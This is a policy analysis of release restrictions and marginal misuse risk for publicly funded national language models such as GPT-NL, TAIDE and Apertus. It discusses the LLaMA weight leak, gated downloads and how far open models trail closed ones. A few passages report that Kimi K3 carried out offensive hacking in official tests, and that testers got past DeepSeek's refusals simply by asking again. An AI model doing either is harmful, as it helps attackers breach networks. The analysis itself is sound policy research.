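The Netherlands has gone furthest in restricting a publicly funded model. TNO, a public applied-research organisation, is building GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, on a public budget of 13.5 million euros. In November 2023, TNO described GPT-NL as the country's "own open" language model (*The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model*, 2023). The project's founder, Selmar Smit, promised in an interview quoted by Computer Weekly that the source data and the algorithm would be completely public, but he did not mention the weights.

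According to TNO's *GPT-NL*, the project publishes its source code and detailed information about its data, but releases the weights only under a "controlled licence". Companies like DeepSeek do the reverse. TNO wants to know who is using the model so that it can tell them about changes, for example after a supplier of training data withdraws. Restricting the weights would also seem sensible to someone worried about misuse, though that is not TNO's reason for doing it.

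GPT-NL trains only on material it has permission to use. In July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Dutch commercial news publishers, which had good reason to worry that a model could reproduce their articles. The developers added technical measures to prevent this. If the model were publicly downloadable, anyone could spend as long as they liked trying to extract articles or remove those measures through further training.

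The GPT-NL project first planned to let data suppliers leave whenever they wanted. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) says this failed because TNO can't keep retraining the model and would also have to make sure that every customer was using the latest version. Now, when a supplier leaves, TNO either tries to stop the content from appearing in the model's answers or keeps paying the supplier until the next version comes out. So even a developer with a full list of its users did not think it could reliably replace their copies.

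The licence also has to bring in money. GPT-NL couldn't afford to pay for data in advance, so it promised suppliers half of the revenue from commercial licences and will spend the other half on continuing the project, according to slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL* (2025). A free public download would leave very little to share. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the subsidy's conditions also require the project to recover its running costs. Most of the funding terms discussed so far either require openness or don't mention it, whereas this grant pushes a publicly funded developer to charge for its model.

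Charging has made it harder to get data. UKB (2025), the association of Dutch university libraries, advised its members that GPT-NL falls under the EU's copyright exception for commercial text mining, because the model is meant for businesses as well as researchers. That exception lets authors refuse to have their work mined, which they can't do when the mining is purely for scientific research. The libraries' copyright group concluded that students' existing theses could not be used unless each former student agreed.

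The project also left out Wikipedia. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by Paul Keller, attributes this to a fear that Wikipedia's licence might oblige TNO to release the model as open source. Keller thinks the fear is almost certainly unfounded. If he is right, the project unnecessarily excluded the best free collection of Dutch text to keep control of the weights.

Keller compared provisional test results and found that the smaller version of Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four Dutch measures, although it is smaller than GPT-NL and wasn't built specifically for Dutch. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and GPT-NL had not yet had its final training. But customers can download Apertus for free, and if that keeps GPT-NL's revenue small, half of it won't do much for journalism. GPT-NL's quality was also hard to judge. As of June 2026 nobody with access had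 described its performance on the record, and the test results came from a technical document that TNO had quietly published. TNO planned a wider release, including access for researchers, for the second half of 2026, and in November the publisher DPG Media was testing the model in its newsroom.

The licence terms on Taiwan's state-funded TAIDE protect a different kind of owner, the companies whose models it builds on. Meta's licence for Llama 3 required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama 3", which is why one TAIDE model is called Llama3-TAIDE. It also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. TAIDE later used Google's Gemma models, whose terms reserve a right to restrict misuse remotely, much as BLOOM's do. Taiwan's science council could not have waived any of these terms, however open it wanted the model to be.

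### Telling the motives apart

The table lists the main restrictions by purpose. It omits the current gate on the small GPT-SW3 model, because AI Sweden hasn't explained it.

| Restriction | What users have to do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM's licence | Avoid 13 kinds of use | Preventing misuse |
| GPT-SW3's first gate | Apply and promise not to cause harm | Preventing misuse |
| GPT-SW3's 2023 licence | Follow a use policy | Preventing misuse |
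| Falcon's use policy | Avoid listed uses | Preventing misuse |
| Falcon 40B's first licence | Pay a royalty above $1 million | Revenue |
| Falcon 180B's hosting rule | Get permission to sell hosted access | Revenue |
| Solar Open 2's naming rule | Display Upstage's brand | Commercial recognition |
| K-EXAONE's distribution rule | Reach an agreement with LG | Revenue |
| GPT-NL's fee | Pay for a professional licence | Recovering costs and paying data owners |
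| GPT-NL's register of users | Identify themselves | Protecting data owners |
| TAIDE's inherited terms | Accept Meta's or Google's conditions | Protecting the base model's owner |

Seven of the eleven restrictions protect somebody's income, brand or property. The four aimed at misuse are fairly weak, since under three of them anyone can download the model and is only asked to use it responsibly afterwards.

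If a developer will lift a restriction for money, its motive is probably commercial. A developer worried that its model could help someone build a weapon wouldn't sell that person permission to use it. Businesses could satisfy Falcon's royalty requirement by paying it, and they can resolve K-EXAONE's distribution restriction by making a deal with the developer, which suggests that both restrictions are commercial.

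The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on the AI Act. A developer loses the lighter duties for open-source models if its licence limits use to research, or requires payment or a separate commercial agreement. It can keep the lighter duties if the licence contains proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. Under these guidelines, K-EXAONE and GPT-NL would probably not qualify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, is stricter. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". BLOOM's licence does not meet this requirement because it forbids some uses.

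### The week-long gate around LLaMA

The best-known attempt to gate a model's weights failed in about a week. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers, approving applications case by case, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Around 3 March somebody posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people copy files directly from one another's computers.

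Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted or linked to the files. The notices made copies slightly harder to find, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. By the middle of March a programmer had LLaMA running on an ordinary laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain about how easily the model had leaked. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone, including businesses, who accepted its terms.

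LLaMA was a weak model by current standards, and the leak did no known harm on the scale of a large cyberattack. The episode mostly matters for what it took to defeat the gate, which was one dishonest or careless recipient. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of letting the weights out, the chance that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model behind a gate that admits every interested researcher will probably leak if enough people want it. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the risk of a leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. These numbers are invented, and real recipients aren't all equally careful, but the risk still grows as more people get access. GPT-SW3 used nearly the same kind of gate and seems to have avoided a public leak, most likely because few outsiders wanted a Swedish model.

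### What application forms and licences can do

An application form stops some people. A teenager curious about malware may not bother to invent a research project and wait a week for an answer, particularly if another model can be downloaded immediately. The form also leaves a record, which helps investigators if something goes wrong and may make applicants more careful.

Gated downloads work much less well against a determined attacker. A university email address shows that an applicant belongs to a university, but not what they intend to do with the model. An intelligence service could recruit a student, break into an approved laboratory's server, or wait for a leak. Once the weights leak, the download record covers only the first recipients, not everyone who has the model.

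A licence is enforced through courts, so it works on people who can be identified and found, and who have something to lose. This makes it quite effective for commercial purposes. LG can expect a Korean software company to respect the K-EXAONE terms, because LG would notice a rival product and could sue. Disputes under AI Sweden's licence go to arbitration in Stockholm, and courts in most countries will enforce foreign arbitration awards. Use restrictions can also influence law-abiding organisations without a lawsuit. For example, a hospital's lawyers will read BLOOM's clause on medical advice before it deploys the model.

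A ransomware gang is already committing crimes far more serious than breaching a software licence. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover that the gang had used its model rather than another, identify the gang's members and find assets to claim against, all after the damage had been done.

Licences are weaker still against people who got the weights from a leak. They never agreed to a contract with the developer, so the developer would have to rely on copyright or another property right. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a computer produced in training. A developer may have a better claim under trade-secret law while it keeps a model confidential, but that protection weakens as the weights spread.

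Neither a gated download nor a restrictive licence lets a publisher take back a copy of a model. AI Sweden can order a user to delete the model, but it can't check whether the user has done so. Restrictive terms therefore mostly burden the users a government has least reason to worry about, such as a small company that won't use a model without clear permission.

### The best case for gates

A good download gate could still be worthwhile for a national model close to having hazardous capabilities, as long as nobody expects the gate to last forever.

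Gating downloads gives outside researchers time to test a model before its public release, which helps because a developer's own staff can't try everything. If the researchers find something alarming when only 20 organisations have copies, the developer can ask them to delete the model, with a decent chance that all of them will. After a public release, the developer could only issue a warning. GPT-SW3's early release worked roughly like this, although the team was looking for biased and offensive text rather than attack capabilities.

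A register of who has the model also lets the developer send a fix to everyone on it. TNO introduced its register for the sake of data owners, but could also use it to warn customers about a security flaw.

The strongest argument for gated downloads is that defenders can get the weights first. A developer could give copies to a few dozen power companies and other organisations with offline systems, after checking their security and signing contracts with real penalties. Contracts also work best with such organisations, because they are easy to find and have reputations and assets to protect. Putting the same model on Hugging Face behind a form that asks for an email address would have almost none of these advantages.

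Even a careful gate has drawbacks. Vetting applicants takes staff, and a small public team that answers requests once a week is not equipped to do it. Outsiders also get less chance to check the developer's claims, as the uncertainty over GPT-NL's quality showed. The choice of recipients can be unfair too. Both of GPT-SW3's gates favoured academics over companies, including Swedish companies whose taxes had helped pay for the model. Under the second gate, a university in Portugal would get access before a business in Gothenburg.

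A funder could limit these drawbacks by requiring the developer to state, when it introduces a gate, what the gate is for and what would end it. A gate for testing should end when the tests are finished, and one that gives defenders a head start should end on a set date. If a developer can't name any test result that would lead it to remove the gate, its reason is probably commercial, and the funder can decide whether it meant to fund that.

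## How much risk a trailing public model adds

Most national models trail the best open-weight models from companies, so publishing another should hardly change what a criminal or a hostile state can do. Supporters of open release therefore argue against closing national models at all. An attacker who finds a national model behind an application form can download a better one from a Chinese company instead. The argument holds for most national models so far, but it depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, which no ministry controls.

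### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the chance of a given harm with the release minus the chance without it, given everything else available:

marginal risk = P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release)

"Everything else" covers other models, search engines, textbooks and hacking tools, as well as the defences people already have.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted this approach from computer security and applied it to open weights. They ask an assessor to go through six steps:

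1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed were incomplete by this standard. For example, a researcher might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether a web search gives the same information. The model may still be dangerous, but the study doesn't show that releasing it added risk.

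Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models let non-experts make such images and nobody had a good way to stop them.

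In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reported no known evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assessment needs revisiting because open models can now carry out parts of an attack by themselves.

The paper acknowledges that its framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

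AI companies have since adopted the idea for their own decisions. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same.

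Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. Developers who do make the comparison use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice can decide the result, because a model that adds no risk relative to a 2026 baseline might add a great deal relative to a 2022 one.

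### How far national models trail

South Korea's national models are the easiest to compare with corporate ones. The Korean science ministry based 25 of the 100 points in its August 2026 evaluation on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, compiles from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) gives the scores of the four Korean entries. The score for Kimi K3 comes from Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026), the scores for the other Chinese models come from Willison (2026), and the score for the American closed model comes from Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026).

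| Model | Type | Score, July or August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | Closed | 63 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Corporate open weights | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Corporate open weights | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Corporate open weights | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Corporate open weights | 52 |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | Korean project, eliminated in August | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | Korean project | 37 |
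| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | Korean project | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | Korean project | 31 |

Small differences in index scores mean little, because the scores depend on which tests are included. But Kan and colleagues write that a gap of ten points or more has almost always corresponded to a clear step up in ability. The three models still in the Korean project were 20 to 26 points below Kimi K3.

Motif's model, Motif 3, did far better, scoring above Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the two best American open models at the time. The ministry eliminated it because outside experts and test users ranked it last. But even Motif 3 scored below Qwen 3.8 27B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, so an attacker looking for a strong free model would have had no reason to choose the Korean one.

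European national models are probably further behind. Sanders and Schneier compared the first Apertus, released in September 2025, to GPT-3.5. That would put it almost three years behind the frontier at release. K2 Horizon's flagship is stronger, at least on the command-line test its developers report, but it also trailed the closed models they chose for comparison.

The corporate models have improved since the summer. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 lead the open models with more than 150 billion parameters. Across all sizes, Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, followed by GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small. None of these comes from a national programme. Inkling 2 Small is American, so Motif 3 is no longer the best open model from outside China.

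### How far the best open models trail closed ones

Most estimates put the best open models several months behind the best closed ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, based on outside data. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the gap on the Intelligence Index was six points in April 2026.

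Kimi K3 started an argument about these figures in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at four months or more, probably six, and thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practice.

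Skill at building web pages is weak evidence of skill at hacking, but official testers have directly measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on long simulated attacks as those released almost seven months earlier. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The institute warned that its result doesn't show how soon open models will match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

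Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models but didn't close it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

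On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. A national model capable of arbitrary code execution would have added a lot of risk in July 2026, even if it scored poorly on the general index, so an assessor has to compare models on the specific dangerous skill.

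Price also affects which models attackers can use. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A national model would have to be very cheap, or much better than DeepSeek, to attract an attacker who can already use DeepSeek.

### A worked example

Suppose assessors estimate the chance of one kind of large cyberattack within a year. They consider a national model and a stronger corporate model, both free to download. The numbers in this example are invented.

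| What attackers can download | Chance of an attack within a year |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 2% |
| The national model only | 5% |
| The corporate model only | 10% |
| Both models | 10.1% |

If the corporate model is already available, publishing the national model raises the chance from 10% to 10.1%, a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. Most attackers use the stronger model, and the increase comes from the few who find some use for the weaker one.

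Now suppose the corporate model is unavailable. Publishing the same national model then raises the chance from 2% to 5%, so the marginal risk is 3 percentage points, 30 times what it was with the corporate model available.

A company can't really withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones, and the old copies then gradually fall behind. If a later national model overtakes them and raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 13%, it adds the same 3 percentage points as it would if attackers had no corporate model.

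Even the smaller figure may be too much added risk if the harm is severe. If the attack would cost 10 billion euros, an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk adds an expected loss of 10 million euros a year, almost twice what Portugal put into Amália. To justify the release, the public would have to get at least 10 million euros a year more value from being able to download the model than from using it on a government server.

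### When a weaker model still adds risk

The example assumes that attackers treat the national model as an inferior substitute. Williams and colleagues examine similar reasoning by companies that weaken their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. They say this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

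The publicity a national model gets from a government launch probably adds little risk. A local amateur might see the news and try that model first, but anyone serious enough to plan a large attack will have heard of DeepSeek and Qwen.

The size of the strongest models makes it harder for attackers to switch to them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and a small criminal group is unlikely to own the hardware to run it. A national model should therefore be compared with the best model that a given attacker can run. Among models of modest size, it is unlikely to beat Qwen 3.8 27B, which takes up about 54 gigabytes, but a very good 9-billion-parameter national model could still be the best choice for someone with only a laptop.

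#### Specialised training

A general capability index can miss a model's dangerous strength in one field. A national laboratory that trained a model on unpublished virology experiments might produce one that is mediocre at coding but better at biology than any other downloadable model. South Korea's planned cybersecurity models raise the same concern about hacking, because their training data comes partly from the country's own infrastructure.

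General scores are particularly poor evidence of a model's ability in biology. In the comparison OpenAI made before releasing gpt-oss, the best models scored within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. When scores are that close, a model could be far behind on the general index but hardly behind on the questions that matter to someone making a weapon. Publishing it might still add little risk, since the other models are available too, but the assessor would have to test it on biology to establish this.

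#### Languages that other models serve poorly

A national model may be the best available in Basque, Romansh or Latvian. This matters for fraud because a fake email from a bank or a colleague has to sound native to be convincing. Deceptive emails are also a common way into a company's network, so an attacker could use the national model to write the email and Kimi K3 to attack the network afterwards. Williams and colleagues doubt the third condition because of combinations like this.

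Language matters much less for the technical part of an attack. Software flaws are the same in Riga as in London, and someone who reads only Latvian can ask another model to translate. A developer worried about this exception should compare how well its model and the strongest open ones write fraudulent messages in the national language. This comparison would cost little.

#### Sensitive state data

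If a model has memorised patients' records or the layout of a power station's network, the availability of a better Chinese model doesn't reduce the risk of disclosing them. Nobody else has the information, so the whole risk comes from the release. Even a very weak model can leak a document word for word.

The developer's choice of training data affects this risk far more than the model's rank does. A team that keeps confidential files out of the training data removes most of the risk and can still publish the model. Domyn, which wants government text for EUROPA, and the Korean cybersecurity consortium will find it harder to keep such files out.

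#### Weaker refusal training

A small public team may not train its model to refuse dangerous requests as thoroughly as a large company would. This doesn't add considerable risk, because the corporate open models don't refuse reliably. Kimi K3 attempted offensive hacking throughout the official tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused occasionally, and UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A skilled attacker can also fine-tune refusals away, so weak refusals mainly matter for people who would give up after one refusal.

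Accidents need a separate assessment. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people using a risky model. If a ministry puts a risky national model into every school, a better model elsewhere doesn't protect the pupils. This is a good reason to test the model before deploying it, but only a weak reason to withhold the weights, because the ministry could expose the same pupils to the same harms through a closed service.

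### Whether companies will keep publishing

The case for releasing trailing models assumes a steady supply of strong corporate ones, which commercial pressure could interrupt. *특이점이 안 온다* (2026), a Korean newsletter essay whose title means "The singularity isn't coming", argues that Chinese companies had begun to close their flagship models by the spring. It reports that Alibaba closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, Zhipu closed GLM-5.1, and MiniMax required a separate licence for commercial use of its 2.7 model. According to the essay, daily token use had grown from 1.2 trillion in early 2024 to 1,400 trillion in March 2026, and with so many potential customers, companies had less reason to give their best models away.

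This is one commentator's account, and later releases have partly contradicted it. Zhipu, now Z.ai, published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. The essay predicted more broadly that companies would close their flagship models and release only small ones. That may still happen, but Qwen 3.8 27B shows how strong a small model can be, so a company could keep its flagship closed and still publish a model better than most national models.

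#### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could also restrict the supply. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not API access. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

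Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 additions are on the prohibited list, which would ban their export. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. China would thus treat sensitive training data as a reason not to export a model's technology, as a cautious European ministry might.

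The exemption clearly protects models that are already public, but its effect on new ones is less certain. An unreleased flagship containing restricted technology is not yet public, so it might need a licence before anyone uploads it. Even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to delay or refuse. Since 16 October, companies have already had to register certain transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

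The exclusion for APIs might matter more than the exemption for open source. If a company can sell foreigners access to its model without a licence but might need one to publish the weights, selling access is easier than publishing as well as more profitable. The United States took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it treated API access to Anthropic's models as an export.

#### The American debate

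Americans disagree about whether to restrict Chinese open models, compete with them, or do both. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. In early February two members of the House proposed keeping DeepSeek off government devices. These lawmakers worried mostly about dependence on China and the security of Americans' data.

The technology industry has lobbied for open weights in general. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, concedes that modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The letter is about American leadership and doesn't defend Chinese models. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software and would benefit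 from free models.

An American ban on Chinese models would barely change which models attackers can get. A company in Ohio would stop using Qwen, but a criminal could still download it from a server abroad. A ban could reduce the supply of open models indirectly if Chinese developers lost foreign customers and had less reason to publish. More American releases would add to the supply and make it less dependent on decisions in Beijing.

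Open models may also depend on access to closed ones. Thezvi describes Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled", meaning its developers trained it partly on another model's answers. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop offering API access to their most capable models. Developers elsewhere would then lose a source of training data, and the gap might widen again. The open letter asks policymakers not to restrict distillation broadly, so its signatories evidently consider it important.

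#### What a national programme would face if the supply stopped

If companies stopped releasing open models, the baseline would stay where it is, because everyone would keep the existing ones, and national models would then catch up. Motif came within ten points of Kimi K3 with about $15 million of computing, so a well-funded state programme might need only a year or two to pass the baseline.

A government might promise to publish its next model on the grounds that better ones have always been available. EUROPA's developers have already promised to publish, and South Korea's frontier programme aims to match or pass the best Chinese open models. If either succeeds, its model will no longer trail. A comparison with the best downloadable model is valid only on the day an assessor makes it, so the assessor should repeat it whenever that model changes and again just before the upload.

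### The ratchet objection

Total risk can rise through a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than one percentage point to the chance of a large attack. After ten such releases, the chance may have risen from 10% to 20%, although every developer followed the rule. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so comparing a new release with the baseline never shows the total increase.

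*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If every developer compares its model with those already available, each new model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues add that the least careful developer then sets the standard for the others.

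In the worked example, blame also depends on release order. If the corporate model comes out first, it adds 8 points and the national model adds 0.1. If the national model comes out first, it adds 3 points and the corporate model adds 5.1. The total is 8.1 either way, but each developer looks much more responsible for the risk when it releases first, so developers have a reason to wait for someone else to go first.

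A national model that really does trail the others by 20 points leaves the baseline almost unchanged, and withholding it wouldn't lower the baseline. The baseline rises when someone publishes a more dangerous model than any before it, as Moonshot may have done with Kimi K3. The ratchet objection is much stronger against a state that publishes a model slightly ahead of the others and calls the difference small.

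Critics answer with an analogy from the essay *marginal risk is bs*, in which a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic discovers that another laboratory is equally careless. The second laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the first's.

How much risk a trailing public model adds depends on the type of risk. If two models would help the same attacker do the same thing, they are mostly substitutes, and the weaker one adds little risk. But if the danger is that a model might act harmfully by itself, each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. The risks then nearly add up, as they would for two careless laboratories that could each have a leak. A government can therefore argue that a trailing model adds little risk of misuse, but it can't use the same argument for loss of control.

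The essay also objects that thinking this way discourages cooperation. Each government can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve nothing, even if all of them would be safer under a common limit. This objection is serious for countries that can train frontier models but weaker for Portugal or Sweden, because an agreement among countries with trailing models would leave the Chinese and American models available.

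A practical remedy is to compare each model with two baselines. Comparing it with the best model already available shows what withholding it would achieve, and comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, shows how far total risk has risen. The draft grant clause uses only the first comparison, so an assessor could approve a long series of small increases in risk. A funder could add a ceiling on total risk, as older industries do. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

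Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for language models. Developers instead set thresholds for what a model can do, as a rough substitute for the chance of harm. If the corporate models had already passed a ceiling of this kind, it would keep a weaker national model closed without making anyone safer. The funder could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to a model that beats every available one at a dangerous skill, or that adds something the others lack, such as confidential data about the country's power stations.

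## What spreads after release and what safeguards survive

An assessor compares a national model with its rivals on the day of release, but copies of the model's weights and models derived from them continue to spread for years. Knowledge of how to train such a model also spreads, and it can help a government that never downloads the weights.

Apertus is a good case to follow, because its developers published nearly everything and there are figures for its first year.

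### Apertus after a year

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derivative versions.

The download figure is a poor guide to how many people use the model. An automated system may download the same files every time it starts, while a single download can serve a whole university. The figure also excludes copies that people get elsewhere. Soon after the release of Apertus 1.5, for example, the Hugging Face user andreasmartin published *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, a version without the parts that handle images and sound. People who download that version aren't included in the Swiss developers' count or their list of users' email addresses.

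The count of derivatives is more likely to be too low than too high, because companies that fine-tune Apertus on their own servers have no reason to tell Lavrovsky, and criminals would want to hide their use of it.

#### The small versions

The developers made some of the derivatives themselves by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, so the student needs less training text.

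In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.7 trillion tokens of Apertus's original training data through the 8-billion-parameter model and stored its 256 highest probabilities for each token. They used these to train smaller models with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The whole process took less than 12% of the computing used to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.5% on six standard tests, compared with 65.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model beat EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained on more than twice as much text.

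The team then compressed the models to run on phones and laptops by storing each weight less precisely. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* lists 16 models in the resulting suite, Apertus Mini, and gives its release date as June 2026. Panferov and colleagues count 24 checkpoints, so the developers' totals depend on what they include.

Outsiders could have done the same with the published weights and data. A large model's size therefore protects the public less than it seems to. If a national model had a hazardous capability, someone with enough computing power might be able to transfer part of that capability to a smaller model that many more people could run.

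#### The chatbot

Current AI, an international partnership that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI, used Apertus for an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that the partnership built the chatbot in seven weeks, after comparing the available open-weight models on criteria such as openness, data origin and range of languages.

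EPFL says it does not operate the chatbot or manage its deployment or user data. Martin Jaggi of the Apertus team welcomed the project as an example of people building on the model "without asking permission".

#### Singapore's version

AI Singapore based a SEA-LION release on Apertus, another state's public model, within about five months of Apertus's own release. The SEA-LION model seems to have been out already when Sanders and Schneier described it as upcoming in late February 2026, since the model card, AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT*, is dated 5 February. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on about 6.4 million instructions with answers, mainly to improve its Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino, Tamil, Burmese and Malay. Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for the work, and the team published the training examples as well as the weights.

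Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the team chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data a model learned from. Teo also said full openness rules out some data, which reduces performance. Singapore hasn't committed to Apertus. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen as other bases for SEA-LION models, and AI Singapore's later *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If the Swiss had kept Apertus closed, Singapore would have lacked its most transparent base, but it would still have had a national model.

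Safety work on a model doesn't necessarily carry over when another developer adapts it. According to a hosting company's copy of the model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, an earlier Qwen-based version, the model "has not been aligned for safety" and users should add their own protections. The warning isn't about the Apertus version, but it shows why a government can't assume that a derivative behaves like the model it tested.

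### Why the training recipe matters more to other states

Releasing training data and code adds little to the risk of individual misuse. But a government planning its own model may need them more than the weights, particularly if it insists on training from scratch, as South Korea does.

When a training recipe is published, a second team could skip many of the experiments by copying the settings that worked. Up to 4 million of the GPU hours spent on Apertus went on experiments and other work outside the final training run. At the commercial prices Sanders and Schneier assume, those hours would cost $24 million to $40 million.

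Another European project could also reuse the Swiss team's data work. The team went back to the original websites behind widely used datasets and removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. Otherwise, the other project would have to repeat that work to comply with the same rules.

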